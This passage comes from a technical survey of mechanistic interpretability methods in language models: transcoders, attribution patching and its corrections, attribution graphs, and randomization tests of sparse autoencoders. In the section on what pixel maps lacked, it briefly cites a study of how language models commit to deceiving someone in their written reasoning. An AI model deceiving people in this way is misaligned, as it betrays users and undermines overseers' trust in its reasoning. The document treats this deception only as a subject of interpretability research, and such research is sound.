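and its loss is ‖y − ŷ‖² + λ·Σ fᵢ. Each feature now has a direction eᵢ that it reads from the residual stream and a direction dᵢ that it writes to it. At any one position, the connection from feature i in one layer to feature j in a later layer is the dot product eⱼ·dᵢ, which is the same for every input. If dᵢ = (0.6, 0.8) and eⱼ = (1, 0.5), the weight is 0.6 + 0.4 = 1, and an activation of 2 in the first feature adds 2 to the second before its ReLU.

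Transcoders therefore restore the fixed weights between named parts that the curve-detector work had relied on. These are virtual weights of the kind the 2021 framework introduced. Connections between different positions in the text still change with the input, because they depend on where the attention heads attend.

In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the outputs of all later MLPs, so a feature that persists through the model doesn't need a new copy in each layer. Sawant and Krejčí give the example of a text about Michael Jordan. One feature responds to the name and another to sport, and together they activate a feature for a discussion of basketball. Since 2025, researchers have used such features as the parts of attribution graphs, which trace how a model reached a single output. Barez and colleagues cover transcoders alongside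 autoencoders and crosscoders, which learn one set of features for several layers. They also cover models trained from the start with sparse features, weights or attention. Attempts to build a more readable model have therefore resumed despite the negative result of 2023.

A transcoder is easier to read, but it replaces the model's computation, whereas an autoencoder only redescribes activations the model has already computed. The transcoder can learn to produce nearly the right output by a different route, and then its weights would not show how the MLP works. In InceptionV1, Cammarata and colleagues read the network's own weights and used their hand-written circuit only as a check. Researchers using transcoders study the substitute first and then have to show that it is faithful by intervening on the original model.

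## Gradient attribution inside language models

Researchers can divide a language model into attention heads and sparse features, but there are far too many of these to examine one at a time. Before explaining a particular output, they have to find out which parts it depended on. Since 2023, they have often done this with the gradient of an output score, which Simonyan and colleagues used for their saliency maps. They compute it with respect to the model's internal activations instead of its input.

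This return to gradients is a little surprising. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency methods. But the new use of gradients began as a project at Anthropic, and Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, gave much of the credit for it to a team that included Olah.

### Copying an activation from one run to another

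The gradient is a shortcut here for activation patching, in which a researcher replaces one activation with its value from another run and measures how the output changes. Nanda's main example uses GPT-2 Small and the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which the model completes with "Mary". In a second prompt, Mary gives the bag, so the right answer is "John". The output measure is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

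The researcher runs the first prompt and stores all the activations. During a run of the second prompt, they overwrite one activation, such as the output of a single head, with its stored value and let the model continue. If the output moves from "John" towards "Mary", the head carries information about which name occurs twice. In both runs, the model also has to recognize that the text is English and that a name should come next, so the comparison leaves this out.

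The direction of copying can change which components look important. Suppose a model gives a certain answer if either of two heads, A or B, detects a clue. Copying A's activation from a prompt with the clue into a run without it produces the answer, so A looks important. Copying the other way changes nothing, because B still detects the clue. If the model needs both heads, the results are reversed. Copying into the run without the clue therefore tests whether a component is sufficient for the answer, and copying from that run into the one with the clue tests whether the component is necessary. Zhang and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found many variants of the method in use and little agreement on how to choose among them.

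Each patch requires a separate run of the model. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) report that the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla has 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position for a 1,024-token prompt. Running the model once for each combination to explain a single output is infeasible.

### One gradient for every component

Attribution patching estimates all these effects together:

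effect ≈ (new activation − old activation) · gradient of the output measure

The gradient comes from the run that would receive the patch. One run of each prompt and one backward pass give every number in the formula, for every component. Nanda estimated that for GPT-2 XL (1,200 heads) and a 100-token prompt, this is about 30,000 times faster than patching each head at each position.

The formula is gradient times input with two changes. It uses activations instead of pixels, and it multiplies the gradient by the change in activation between two runs instead of by the activation itself. If the new activation is zero, the result is the negative of the gradient times the original activation, which is essentially how Olah and Satyanarayan's group scored the hidden units of an image classifier in 2018. If the new activation is the embedding of a different token, GCG uses the same formula to choose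 which tokens to try.

The estimate's error comes from nonlinearities between the patch and the output, such as the thresholds in the two-pixel network. For the image (1, 0.5), the hidden unit h1 has activation 0.5 and a weight of 2 in the score. Replacing its activation with 0 should change the score by (0 − 0.5)·2 = −1, and it does, because there is no threshold between h1 and the score. For the first pixel, the gradient predicts twice the real drop, because both hidden units switch off as the pixel changes.

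Language models have many non-linear steps, but the residual stream carries each component's output forward by addition. When Nanda compared gradient estimates with real patches for the sentence about John and Mary, they agreed well for the outputs of attention heads and most layers, but badly for the whole residual stream and the first MLP. He suggested that replacing the whole residual stream is too large a change for a linear approximation. The first MLP in GPT-2 Small seems to act as an extension of the token embeddings, and there is nothing meaningful halfway between two tokens. Nanda recommended using the method to find hypotheses to test, not to confirm them.

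### Flat slopes and cancelling effects

The estimate fails worst where the model's response is flat. Suppose the output measure is a sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and z is 6 in the original run and −6 in the other. The patch then lowers the output from 0.9975 to 0.0025, a change of −0.995. But the slope at z = 6 is 0.0025, so the estimate is −12 · 0.0025, or about −0.03. Anyone who relied on it would conclude that the component hardly matters, although it determines the output almost completely.

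Averaging the gradient along the path between the two activations solves the problem, as integrated gradients does between a baseline and an image. The slope is close to zero along most of the path but rises to 0.25 near z = 0. The average slope at ten equally spaced points from −6 to 4.8 is 0.0829, which gives an estimate of −0.994.

This happens regularly in attention heads. If a researcher changes the key at only one position, the attention on that position is a sigmoid of its attention score. When a head already gives nearly all its attention to one token, that sigmoid is nearly flat. In the open model Pythia-12B, Kramár and colleagues found many keys and queries with large effects that attribution patching had ranked low. To correct this, they recomputed the attention weights exactly with the new key or query and used the gradient only for the rest of the model. Doing this for all keys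 and queries together takes less compute than two additional runs.

Gradient estimates can also be wrong when a component has opposing effects on the output. Suppose a neuron raises the output by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.90 through a later layer, for a total effect of 0.10. If the gradient overestimates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimate is 1.00 − 0.99 = 0.01, ten times too small. Kramár and colleagues therefore repeat the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the absolute values of the results. In a model with eleven layers, blocking the neuron's own layer would give 0, blocking the later layer that carries the indirect effect would give 1.00, and blocking each of the other nine would give 0.01. Dividing the sum by ten instead of eleven, to compensate for the neuron's own layer, gives 0.109. This is so close to the true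 effect only by luck, but the neuron no longer looks negligible.

Kramár and colleagues concentrated on overlooked components because researchers normally patch only the components with the highest estimated scores. An exaggerated score wastes one run, but researchers never test a component whose score is wrongly close to zero. To limit this risk, the team also patched random groups of low-scoring components and compared the groups that included each component with those that did not. This gives an upper bound, at a chosen confidence level, on the largest effect that the ranking missed.

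They judged methods by how many runs each needed to find and confirm the most important components. On Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, attribution patching beat every alternative they tried, including patching components in blocks, and the two corrections improved it further. It did only somewhat worse when the two prompts were unrelated passages of text. However, they compared only rankings and did not examine how close the estimated effect sizes were to the real ones.

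### From heads to features

Heads and neurons often have several meanings, so a list of the important ones may explain little. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, applied the estimate to the features of sparse autoencoders instead. They trained autoencoders on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream in every layer of Pythia-70M, a very small model, and wrote each activation as

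x = b + Σ fᵢ·dᵢ + ε

which is the autoencoder's usual reconstruction, from feature activations fᵢ and directions dᵢ, plus an error term ε for whatever it missed. Because ε makes the sum exact, this rewriting doesn't change the model's output. But each feature now has its own gradient. If g is the gradient with respect to x, the gradient with respect to fᵢ is g·dᵢ. With g = (2, 1) and dᵢ = (0.6, 0.8), it is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, so removing a feature with activation 3 should lower the output measure by 6.

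Marks and colleagues found that a single gradient estimated the effects accurately except in the first MLP and the early residual stream, where it underestimated them. Averaging ten gradients along the path improved these estimates considerably, so they used the average throughout. They estimated the effects of connections in the same way. For the effect that an upstream part u has through a downstream part d, they multiplied the change in u by the rate at which d responds to u, and then by the gradient of the output measure with respect to d.

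They tested the method on grammar. The model has to continue "The teacher" with "is" and "The teachers" with "are", sometimes with other words in between. After selecting a circuit C of high-scoring parts, they set all the other parts to their average values and computed

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where m(C) is the output measure with only the circuit intact, m(M) is that of the full model and m(∅) is that of a model with every part set to its average. A score of 1 means that the circuit reproduces the model's performance on the task. Fewer than 100 parts recovered most of the performance, while a circuit of neurons needed about 1,500 to recover half.

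This comparison makes the features look better than they are, because the parts include the error terms ε, each of which contains everything the autoencoder missed at that point. Removing the error terms of the residual stream severely disrupted the model. The circuit that Marks and colleagues examined in detail had 86 parts and a faithfulness of only 0.21, meaning that it accounts for about a fifth of the model's performance. Some of its features detect whether the subject is singular or plural, and others carry this information past an intervening clause to the verb, which is a plausible account of how the model does the task.

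Their stronger evidence comes from editing a classifier. They trained it on short biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it could learn gender instead of profession. On balanced data, its output matched gender 87.4% of the time and profession 61.9%. The gradient method selected 67 features, and a person who read examples of each judged 55 irrelevant to profession, such as features for language associated with women. Switching off those 55 raised accuracy on profession to 88.5% and lowered the match with gender to 54.0%, where chance is 50%. After some further training on the original biased data, accuracy on profession was 93.1%, about the same as for a classifier trained on balanced data.

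They could not do the same with neurons, because essentially none were interpretable. Even when they used the balanced data to choose which 55 neurons to switch off, accuracy reached only 75.5%. At least in this case, scoring features rather than neurons made a practical difference.

Researchers also use the estimate to find circuits among ordinary components. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy scored every connection in a model with two forward passes and one backward pass. Their method recovered circuits better than earlier automated methods that used real patches. A later version by Michael Hanna and colleagues averages gradients along a path. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) used that version for all its circuits because it approximates real patches more accurately.

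### What the pixel maps lacked

Attribution patching predicts the result of a specific experiment that a researcher can run on the same model. *The Point of No Return* (2026), a study of how language models commit to deceiving someone in their written reasoning, follows the usual procedure. It ranks attention heads by attribution patching, then patches activations from an honest continuation into the deceptive sentence.

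Saliency maps gave researchers no comparably definite prediction to test, so they mostly judged the maps by eye. They could test a map by covering or blurring parts of the photograph, but this produced images unlike any in the training data. A patched activation at least comes from a real run, although it may never occur together with the activations around it. After proving their impossibility theorems, Bilodeau and colleagues recommended deciding on a question and then running the model to answer it, as this experiment does.

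Attention heads and sparse features are also more useful to score than pixels, whose meaning changes from one photograph to the next. A head or feature is the same component for every input, so a researcher can study it on other text, label it, and test by steering whether the label is right, since it may be wrong.

This argument assumes that activation patching is a good standard, but patching has known weaknesses. In GPT-2 Small, some heads take over when another head fails, so a head can look unimportant when it is patched. The result also applies only to the chosen pair of prompts. The heads that handle the names John and Mary might do something different in other text. Nanda considers nearly all circuits work on transformers to be limited to particular prompts in this way, and thinks the study of curve detectors in image models comes closest to a general account.

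### Where estimate and intervention disagree

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the size of the errors for 14 combinations of model and task. They took the five heads or other components with the largest real effects, averaged the errors of the estimates, and divided by the range of the real effects. The result varied from 7% to 69%. These are some of the combinations for which they also averaged ten gradients along the path:

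| Model | Task | One gradient | Ten gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Which name comes next | 14.8% | 3.2% |
| GPT-2 | Which name comes next | 18.1% | 3.3% |
| GPT-2 | A number greater than the last | 44.1% | 33.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Recalling a fact | 51.7% | 40.6% |
| Pythia-410M | Recalling a fact | 68.7% | 63.9% |

Averaging works about as well for names as it does for the sigmoid, but it helps little for facts. This is puzzling because, in principle, the average gradient along the path gives the exact effect of patching one component if it includes enough points. Ten points might be too few, but another refined method that steps along the path differently left almost the same error for Gemma-2-2B, 40.7%. Something other than curvature seems to separate the estimate from the measurement in these tasks.

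That other method corrects the estimate for the rate at which the gradient itself changes. If δ is the change in activation, g the gradient and H the matrix of second derivatives, the corrected estimate is

g·δ + ½·δᵀHδ

The additional term takes one more backward pass. For the sigmoid, it only improves the estimate from −0.03 to −0.21, because the curve is nearly flat at 6 and the correction doesn't capture the steep part. Splitting the path into five steps and correcting each one gives −0.991. On Llama-3.1-8B, the five-step version reduced the error for names from 19.8% to 3.5%. Zhang and Wang calculate that, for a model of this size, averaging ten gradients separately for each head would take about 25 days per task on a GPU.

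Dividing the size of the same term by the size of the first estimate gives a score that is large when that estimate is unreliable. The sigmoid scores about 6, far above the threshold of 0.3 that Zhang and Wang recommend. On Pythia-410M, this threshold flagged 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half. However, it flagged 40% of all components, and only about a third of the flagged estimates were that wrong.

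Zhang and Wang also traced the error to the non-linearity downstream of the patch, as in the two-pixel network. The curvature of a neuron's own activation function had almost no correlation with the curvature of the whole path to the output, and a correction based on the neuron alone made the estimates much worse.

Gradient estimates of effect size can be far off and still rank attention heads well. On GPT-2's name task, the heads ranked highest by a single gradient included 19 of the 20 with the largest real effects. But one head that detects repeated tokens ranked 7th by real effect and only 27th by the estimate, which was 4.4 times too small. A circuit without this head would lack part of the mechanism for detecting that "John" occurs twice.

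*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026), a follow-up with Minxing Zheng, found that four components of GPT-2 accounted for 80% of attribution patching's total error on test prompts. Components with large errors on one set of prompts also tended to have large errors in the same direction on another, so a few real patches can correct many later estimates.

The worst disagreement comes from π0.5, a model that controls robots by turning camera images and written instructions into movements. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found a correlation of 0.089 between the estimated and real effects in this model, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. When the researchers changed the direction in an instruction, such as left or right, the gradient predicted the largest positive effect of any change they tried, but patching showed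 that the real effect was negative.

These cases are evidence against relying on the gradient alone, especially in a new architecture without calibration. They also support using it inside models, because researchers could find the errors, measure them and often fix them. No comparable measurement existed for the colour of a pixel in a guided backpropagation map.

### Relevance propagation, with a reference to check it against

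Layer-wise relevance propagation, the older family of rules for dividing each unit's score among its inputs, has returned in the same way. In 2025, Farnoush Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, including Nanda, introduced relevance patching, or RelP. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) gives its formula as

(a(x) − a(x′)) · ∂L_rep(x′)/∂a

where a(x) and a(x′) are a component's activations for the two prompts. This is attribution patching except for L_rep, the output measure of a replacement model that computes the same values in the forward direction but follows different rules in the backward pass.

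RelP treats the scaling factor in layer normalization as a constant. For the activation functions in the MLPs, it replaces the local slope with the ratio of the function's output to its input. If the function is zero at zero, this ratio equals the average slope between zero and the current value, so RelP averages the slope of a single function much as integrated gradients averages gradients along a whole path. The method still needs only two forward passes and one backward pass.

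Modified backward passes deserve suspicion because most of those that Sixt and his co-authors tested on image classifiers ignored the later layers. Unlike the relevance rule they analyzed, RelP keeps both positive and negative contributions. More importantly, its estimates could be checked against activation patching. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large on the name task, the reported correlation was above 0.9, compared with almost zero for ordinary attribution patching.

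### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Comparisons like these are hard to combine, because each study uses its own models, tasks and measures. In 2025, Aaron Mueller, Atticus Geiger, Sarah Wiegreffe and colleagues published the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which compares methods on four tasks and five models. It has separate tracks for finding circuits and for finding variables.

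In the circuit track, a method must identify the components and connections that matter most for a task. The benchmark measures how well circuits of different sizes reproduce the model's behaviour. Gradient-based attribution methods and methods that learn which connections to keep did best. Zhang and Wang report that their curvature correction improves the scores further.

The causal-variable track starts from a hypothesis about a quantity that the model computes on the way to its answer, such as the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question. The method has to find the part of a hidden vector that stores this quantity, and swapping that part between two runs should change the answer as the hypothesis predicts. The best method was distributed alignment search, which learns directions in the hidden vector from examples where the correct result of a swap is known. Sparse autoencoder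 features did no better than individual neurons.

The benchmark results therefore support using gradients to find which parts of a model matter, but they also show that sparse features are not always better parts to score. The results of Marks and colleagues do not contradict this, because the tasks differ. A person deciding what to remove from a classifier needs parts with recognizable meanings, while the benchmark scores parts on how well they match a variable specified in advance.

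### Exact attributions in a substitute model

One way to address the trouble that nonlinearity causes for gradients is to build a linear substitute for the model. In March 2025, Emmanuel Ameisen, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic described how to do this in *Circuit Tracing*. A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. For each prompt, the method produces an attribution graph, which is a diagram of features with a number on every connection.

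The construction has three steps:

1. Replace the MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, which imitates their outputs using sparse features.
2. Run the original model on the prompt and add to each layer the difference between the real MLP output and the imitation, so that the substitute gives exactly the same output.
3. Freeze the attention weights and the scaling factors of layer normalization at the values they had in that run.

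Only weighted sums then remain between one feature and the next. The input to feature j, before its own threshold, is

zⱼ = constant + Σ aᵢ·wᵢⱼ

where aᵢ is the activation of an earlier feature or other source, including the errors added in step 2, and wᵢⱼ is the total weight of all the routes from i to j. The gradient of zⱼ with respect to aᵢ is wᵢⱼ however large the activation is, so gradient times activation gives the exact contribution. For neighbouring layers of an image classifier, the contributions were exact for the same reason. Here the property holds across the whole depth of the model.

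The best-known graph shows how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to raise the logit of "Austin". To test this, the researchers replaced the Texas features in the original model with features for California, and its output changed to "Sacramento".

That test was necessary because the attributions are exact only for the substitute. Actually changing one feature can alter the attention weights, which the graph holds fixed, or push another feature across its threshold. The transcoder may also produce the right output through a different computation from the MLPs'. Without the errors added in step 2, the substitute predicted the same next token as the original only about half the time. Because the attention weights are fixed, the graphs also don't explain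 why a head attended to particular tokens.

Lindsey and colleagues judged that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even the successful graphs show only part of the mechanism. The result is still impressive for a commercial model, since the studies of curve detectors took months to explain ten units. But the method fails on most prompts, so it can't yet serve as a routine check on a model's reasoning.

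### Maps over the words of a prompt

Researchers also still make saliency maps in the original sense for language models, scoring tokens instead of pixels. The simplest version multiplies each coordinate of a token's embedding by its gradient and adds up the products to get one score per token. Saphra and Wiegreffe write that language researchers borrowed saliency from computer vision only occasionally, and relied more on attention maps and on tests of what information the activations contain. Barez and colleagues compare the later dispute over whether attention explains a model's output to the earlier one over saliency maps. Circuit studies still use attention patterns to show which tokens a head draws on, but now more often support that reading with an intervention.

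Today, the main users of token maps are application developers, who usually want to know which part of a prompt to change rather than how the model works. Captum, a library for PyTorch models, and Inseq, a library for models that generate text, compute these maps. Google's Learning Interpretability Tool displays them over a prompt, so a developer can see which instruction or example most affected a bad answer. The developer can easily check a map by deleting or rewriting the highlighted words and running the model again.

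A token map can only assign importance to words in the prompt. For the question about Dallas, it could highlight "Dallas" and "capital", but not the intermediate step through Texas, because the word "Texas" does not appear.

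## Sparse autoencoders tested against random baselines

If its label is right, a sparse feature can show an intermediate step such as Texas, which a saliency map over the words of a prompt cannot. But a plausible label may be no more reliable than the sensible-looking saliency maps that failed randomization tests in 2018. Since 2025, researchers have run comparable tests on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). One group randomized the language model, and another left the model unchanged and froze parts of the autoencoder at random values.

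### Autoencoders for untrained models

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) prepared five versions of each Pythia model they studied, with models ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders on the residual stream at several depths, using 100 million tokens of ordinary text for each. The autoencoders had 64 latents for every dimension of the residual stream, and 32 latents could be active at a time.

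| Version | Token embeddings | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Re-randomized, embeddings kept | Trained | Random |
| Re-randomized throughout | Random | Random |
| Step 0 | As before training | As before training |
| Control | A new random vector at every occurrence | Trained |

The re-randomized weights have the same mean and variance as the trained ones, which helps keep the activations at a realistic scale. In the control, the network has its trained weights, but a word is represented by a different vector each time it appears, so the network can't recognize it.

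For each autoencoder, a language model wrote descriptions of 100 latents, and the researchers scored them by fuzzing, the test with marked tokens. In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained model and the random versions overlapped, and only the control was near chance. The random versions were also much closer to the trained model than to the control in how well the autoencoders rebuilt their activations. In the smallest models, the random versions got lower description scores than the trained model, and the gap narrowed as models grew. This fits an earlier result from Bricken and colleagues, whose scores clearly separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one.

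The control scored worst despite having trained weights, while networks with random weights scored well on ordinary text. The description score therefore seems to depend more on regularities in the text than on what the network has learned. It is also insensitive to the autoencoder's quality. In Pythia-1B, autoencoders with only two latents per dimension and four latents active at a time did clearly worse on the reconstruction measures but had similar description scores.

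### How a random network gets describable features

Even in a random model, the word "trainers" has the same embedding vector every time it occurs, and the residual stream carries this vector forward by addition. Activations at different occurrences of the word therefore share a component, and an autoencoder can assign a latent to it. Heap and colleagues found such a latent in layer 12 of Pythia-6.9B at step 0. Its strongest examples concerned coaches at a tennis club, devices for practising medical tasks, and sports shoes, which suggests that it responds to the word regardless of its meaning.

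Written descriptions can obscure how simple these latents are. In a re-randomized model, one latent responded to "Stark" in Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark. The description generated by the language model was that it responded to nouns for individuals or entities that have authority over something.

Text also has the kind of structure that an autoencoder looks for. Any particular word is rare, and the embeddings fit about 50,000 tokens into at most a few thousand dimensions, so the input may already be in superposition. A short calculation shows that multiplying by a random matrix does not remove this structure. Let x = D·z, where z lists the strengths of a few rare features and the columns of D are their directions. A weight matrix W turns this into

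W·x = (W·D)·z

which has the same features with the same strengths, in new directions. Take the three directions used earlier for superposition in two dimensions, (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), and an arbitrary matrix that turns (a, b) into (2a + b, b). The directions become (2, 0), (−0.13, 0.87) and (−1.87, −0.87). An autoencoder trained on the results could find these three directions, although the matrix has learned nothing.

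The argument isn't exact for a whole network, because of the non-linear steps. Heap and colleagues therefore passed artificial data with three sparse features through a small random network with a ReLU. The three features remained visible in the output, and fewer points lay between them than before. Random networks may also create some of the structure. When the researchers used dense random noise as input, autoencoders could rebuild the output almost as sparsely as for sparse input. The experiments don't show whether preserving structure or creating it matters more in transformers.

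The random convolutional networks tested in 2018 also preserved enough of a photograph for guided backpropagation to redraw it. But a guided backpropagation map was supposed to explain the network's choice of class and did not, whereas a latent in a random transformer does respond to "trainers", so that description of it would be true. However, a high average score does not show that the autoencoder has found something the model learned. Heap and colleagues conclude only this, and explicitly leave open the possibility that autoencoders capture more from trained models than from random ones.

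Yona and Greenfeld objected to the randomization tests of saliency maps on the grounds that a random network's map may rightly resemble a trained one's. The same objection applies here. Trained language models, like random ones, have features for single words, so we should expect some similarity between the scores. In 2024, Adam Karvonen and colleagues found that autoencoders extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. In chess, an important idea such as a knight fork doesn't correspond to one rare token.

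### What training adds

To look for a difference that the average scores had missed, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. If pₜ is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token t in its top examples, the entropy is

H = −Σ pₜ · ln pₜ

A latent that responds only to the token "trainers" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of ln 8, or about 2.1. The entropy rose in later layers of trained models, but in random models it tended to be lower and did not rise with depth.

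Latents in the control responded to many tokens for no describable reason, so high entropy alone doesn't indicate an abstract feature. In the random models, latents that responded to more tokens usually had worse descriptions. Only the trained model clearly had latents with both high entropy and high description scores. These are the best candidates for learned features, and averaging over all latents hides them.

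In *SAEBench*, a set of eight measures of autoencoder quality, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) compared trained and random models on tests with known labels. They trained autoencoders with about 16,000 latents on layer 10 of Pythia-1B, once with the model's final weights and once with its weights from before training.

One of the tests is sparse probing. For a label such as a profession or a language, the researchers find the latents whose average activation differs most between texts with and without the label, and train a simple classifier on them. Another test automates the experiment in which Marks and colleagues removed gender from a classifier of professions. It selects latents by their effect on a classifier for gender, sets them to zero and computes

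score = (A_after − A_before) / (A_best − A_before)

where A_before and A_after are the accuracies on profession before and after the edit, and A_best is the accuracy of a classifier trained on profession directly. With the accuracies from the original experiment, and 93.1% as the best possible, the score is (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.1 − 61.9), or about 0.85.

Autoencoders for the trained model did much better on both tests than those for the random model, and preserved more of the model's predictions. Those for the random model did about as well as, or worse than, classifiers that used values from the residual stream directly. The description scores differed only slightly. Karvonen and colleagues used detection instead of fuzzing, which may explain why they found any difference.

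The random model scored higher on one measure, targeted probe perturbation, which tests whether removing the latents most relevant to one class lowers accuracy for that class without lowering it for others. Karvonen and colleagues warn against comparing the two models this way, because classifiers for the random model start from a lower accuracy. That is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't explain why the random model scored higher, since a lower starting point leaves less room for accuracy to fall. Classifiers for a random model may rely on particular words, and latents for single words are easy to remove without affecting other classes.

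Probing the residual stream directly gave 94% accuracy for the trained model and 84% for the random one. Many of the tasks, such as identifying a text's language or subject, require little more than knowing which words the text contains. Without the random baseline, researchers would not know that accuracy in the eighties on such tasks is poor evidence that a model has learned a concept.

### Freezing parts of the autoencoder

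Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model intact and restricted what the autoencoder could learn. They trained three restricted versions:

- The frozen decoder has random directions that never change, while the encoder learns normally.
- The soft-frozen decoder also starts with random directions, but each may change as long as its cosine similarity to the starting direction stays at 0.8 or above.
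- The frozen encoder has random weights, so the autoencoder can learn only its decoder and the thresholds above which latents become active.

The researchers trained all versions on 500 million tokens and compared them with ordinary autoencoders. One measure was explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the autoencoder reproduces. It is 1 if the reconstruction is perfect and 0 if the autoencoder always returns the average activation. Another measure was RAVEL, which tests whether one fact can be changed without changing others. They replace some of the latent values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" and check whether the model now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language.

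These are the results for one common design, BatchTopK, in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with about 160 active latents per token:

| Version | Explained variance | Probing with one latent | Probing with five latents | Editing facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

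For descriptions, the soft-frozen version scored 0.88 and the fully trained one 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues overstate their result when they write that their baselines match fully trained autoencoders. Their summary compares the trained autoencoder with whichever baseline did best on each measure, and no single baseline came close on all of them. In their significance tests, which used three training runs per version, the fully trained autoencoders were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing with one latent and 20 of 30 for editing. With only three runs, a real difference can easily fail to reach significance, so the other 19 comparisons are not evidence that the versions are equal.

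The soft-frozen decoder is also much less random than its name suggests. Each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction, which lets it turn by up to 37 degrees. It can then be 0.8 times the starting direction plus 0.6 times any direction at right angles to it (0.8² + 0.6² = 1), so a latent's similarity to a true feature can reach about 0.6. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the closest of 73,728 completely random directions would typically have a similarity to the feature of only about 0.09. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of an arbitrary feature lying within the permitted range of any latent is below 10⁻³¹⁵. This rules out a full match, but a partial match might still be good enough for these tests.

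Stricter limits weaken this objection but don't remove it. With a required similarity of 0.95, the learned part could be at most 0.31. Explained variance fell from 0.79 to 0.69, but the probing score fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68.

The descriptions cover when each latent activates, which the encoder can still learn in both decoder baselines. Good descriptions are therefore less surprising for these baselines than for the frozen encoder, where random weights determine which passages activate a latent most. Only about 30% of the frozen encoder's latents had description scores above 0.7, where guessing gives 0.5. Some of these latents seemed to represent abstract ideas, but the researchers chose their examples from the best-scoring ones.

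RAVEL's editing score averages success at changing the intended fact with success at leaving other facts alone, so an edit that does nothing would get 0 on the first and 1 on the second, or 0.5 overall. The frozen decoder's 0.55 is therefore a poor result. In layer 19 of Gemma and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, every version, including the fully trained ones, scored between 0.48 and 0.53. The lack of a difference there mostly shows that none of the autoencoders supported useful edits in those layers.

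The case against sparse probing is stronger. An autoencoder whose directions stayed fixed during training scored 0.69, compared with 0.72 for a fully trained one. The test picks the best latent for each label from 73,728 candidates, and some of these will correlate with the label by chance. A score of 0.72 on its own is weak evidence that the autoencoder found the concept.

### Looking for features that are known to exist

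Korznikov and colleagues also created artificial activations with known features, as *Toy Models of Superposition* had done on a smaller scale. The features were 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, and each data point was a sum of about 20 of them with varying strengths. They gave each of four autoencoder designs 3,200 latents and the right number of active latents.

When all features were equally common, three of the four designs explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features. With BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9% of the features. TopK fixes the number of active latents for every input, while BatchTopK fixes it only on average over a batch. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the stricter rule leaves less room for alternative solutions.

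They then made some features thousands of times rarer than others, which is closer to what researchers see in language models. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7 to 9%, almost all of them among the most common. This follows from the training objective, because ignoring a feature that appears once in 100,000 inputs adds almost nothing to the average error. The missing features may be the important ones for someone looking for a rare and dangerous behaviour.

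The artificial task may be harder than the real one in some respects. It has one active feature for every 5 dimensions, while the Gemma autoencoders in the table had one active latent for every 14. But TopK succeeded when the features were equally common, so density alone did not make recovery impossible. The experiment shows that an autoencoder can reconstruct its inputs well while finding almost none of the features, but it doesn't show how often this happens in language models.

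An autoencoder can also learn a wrong feature because it lowers the sparsity penalty. Suppose "mammal" and "pig" have directions at right angles, each of length 1, and a text about pigs activates both. With one latent for each, the total activity is 2. A single latent that points halfway between them can reconstruct the same activation with an activity of √2, or about 1.41. The penalty therefore favours a latent for pigs that also encodes being a mammal, and another for mammals other than pigs, which is called feature absorption. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of a latent for words starting with S that responds to 95% of them and inexplicably misses the rest. Anyone who labelled it from its top examples would not notice the exceptions.

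SAEBench found that as the number of latents grew, reconstruction and description scores generally improved, but absorption worsened in most designs. Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn features at several levels of detail together, largely avoided this. They did best on absorption, editing and the removal of unwanted correlations at the usual levels of sparsity, but were slightly worse at reconstruction. However, Matryoshka was among the designs that recovered few features in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data. TopK had an advantage on that data, but it didn't carry over to Gemma, where TopK's frozen versions remained competitive. Researchers therefore can't rely on a single ranking to choose a design.

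### Against simpler methods

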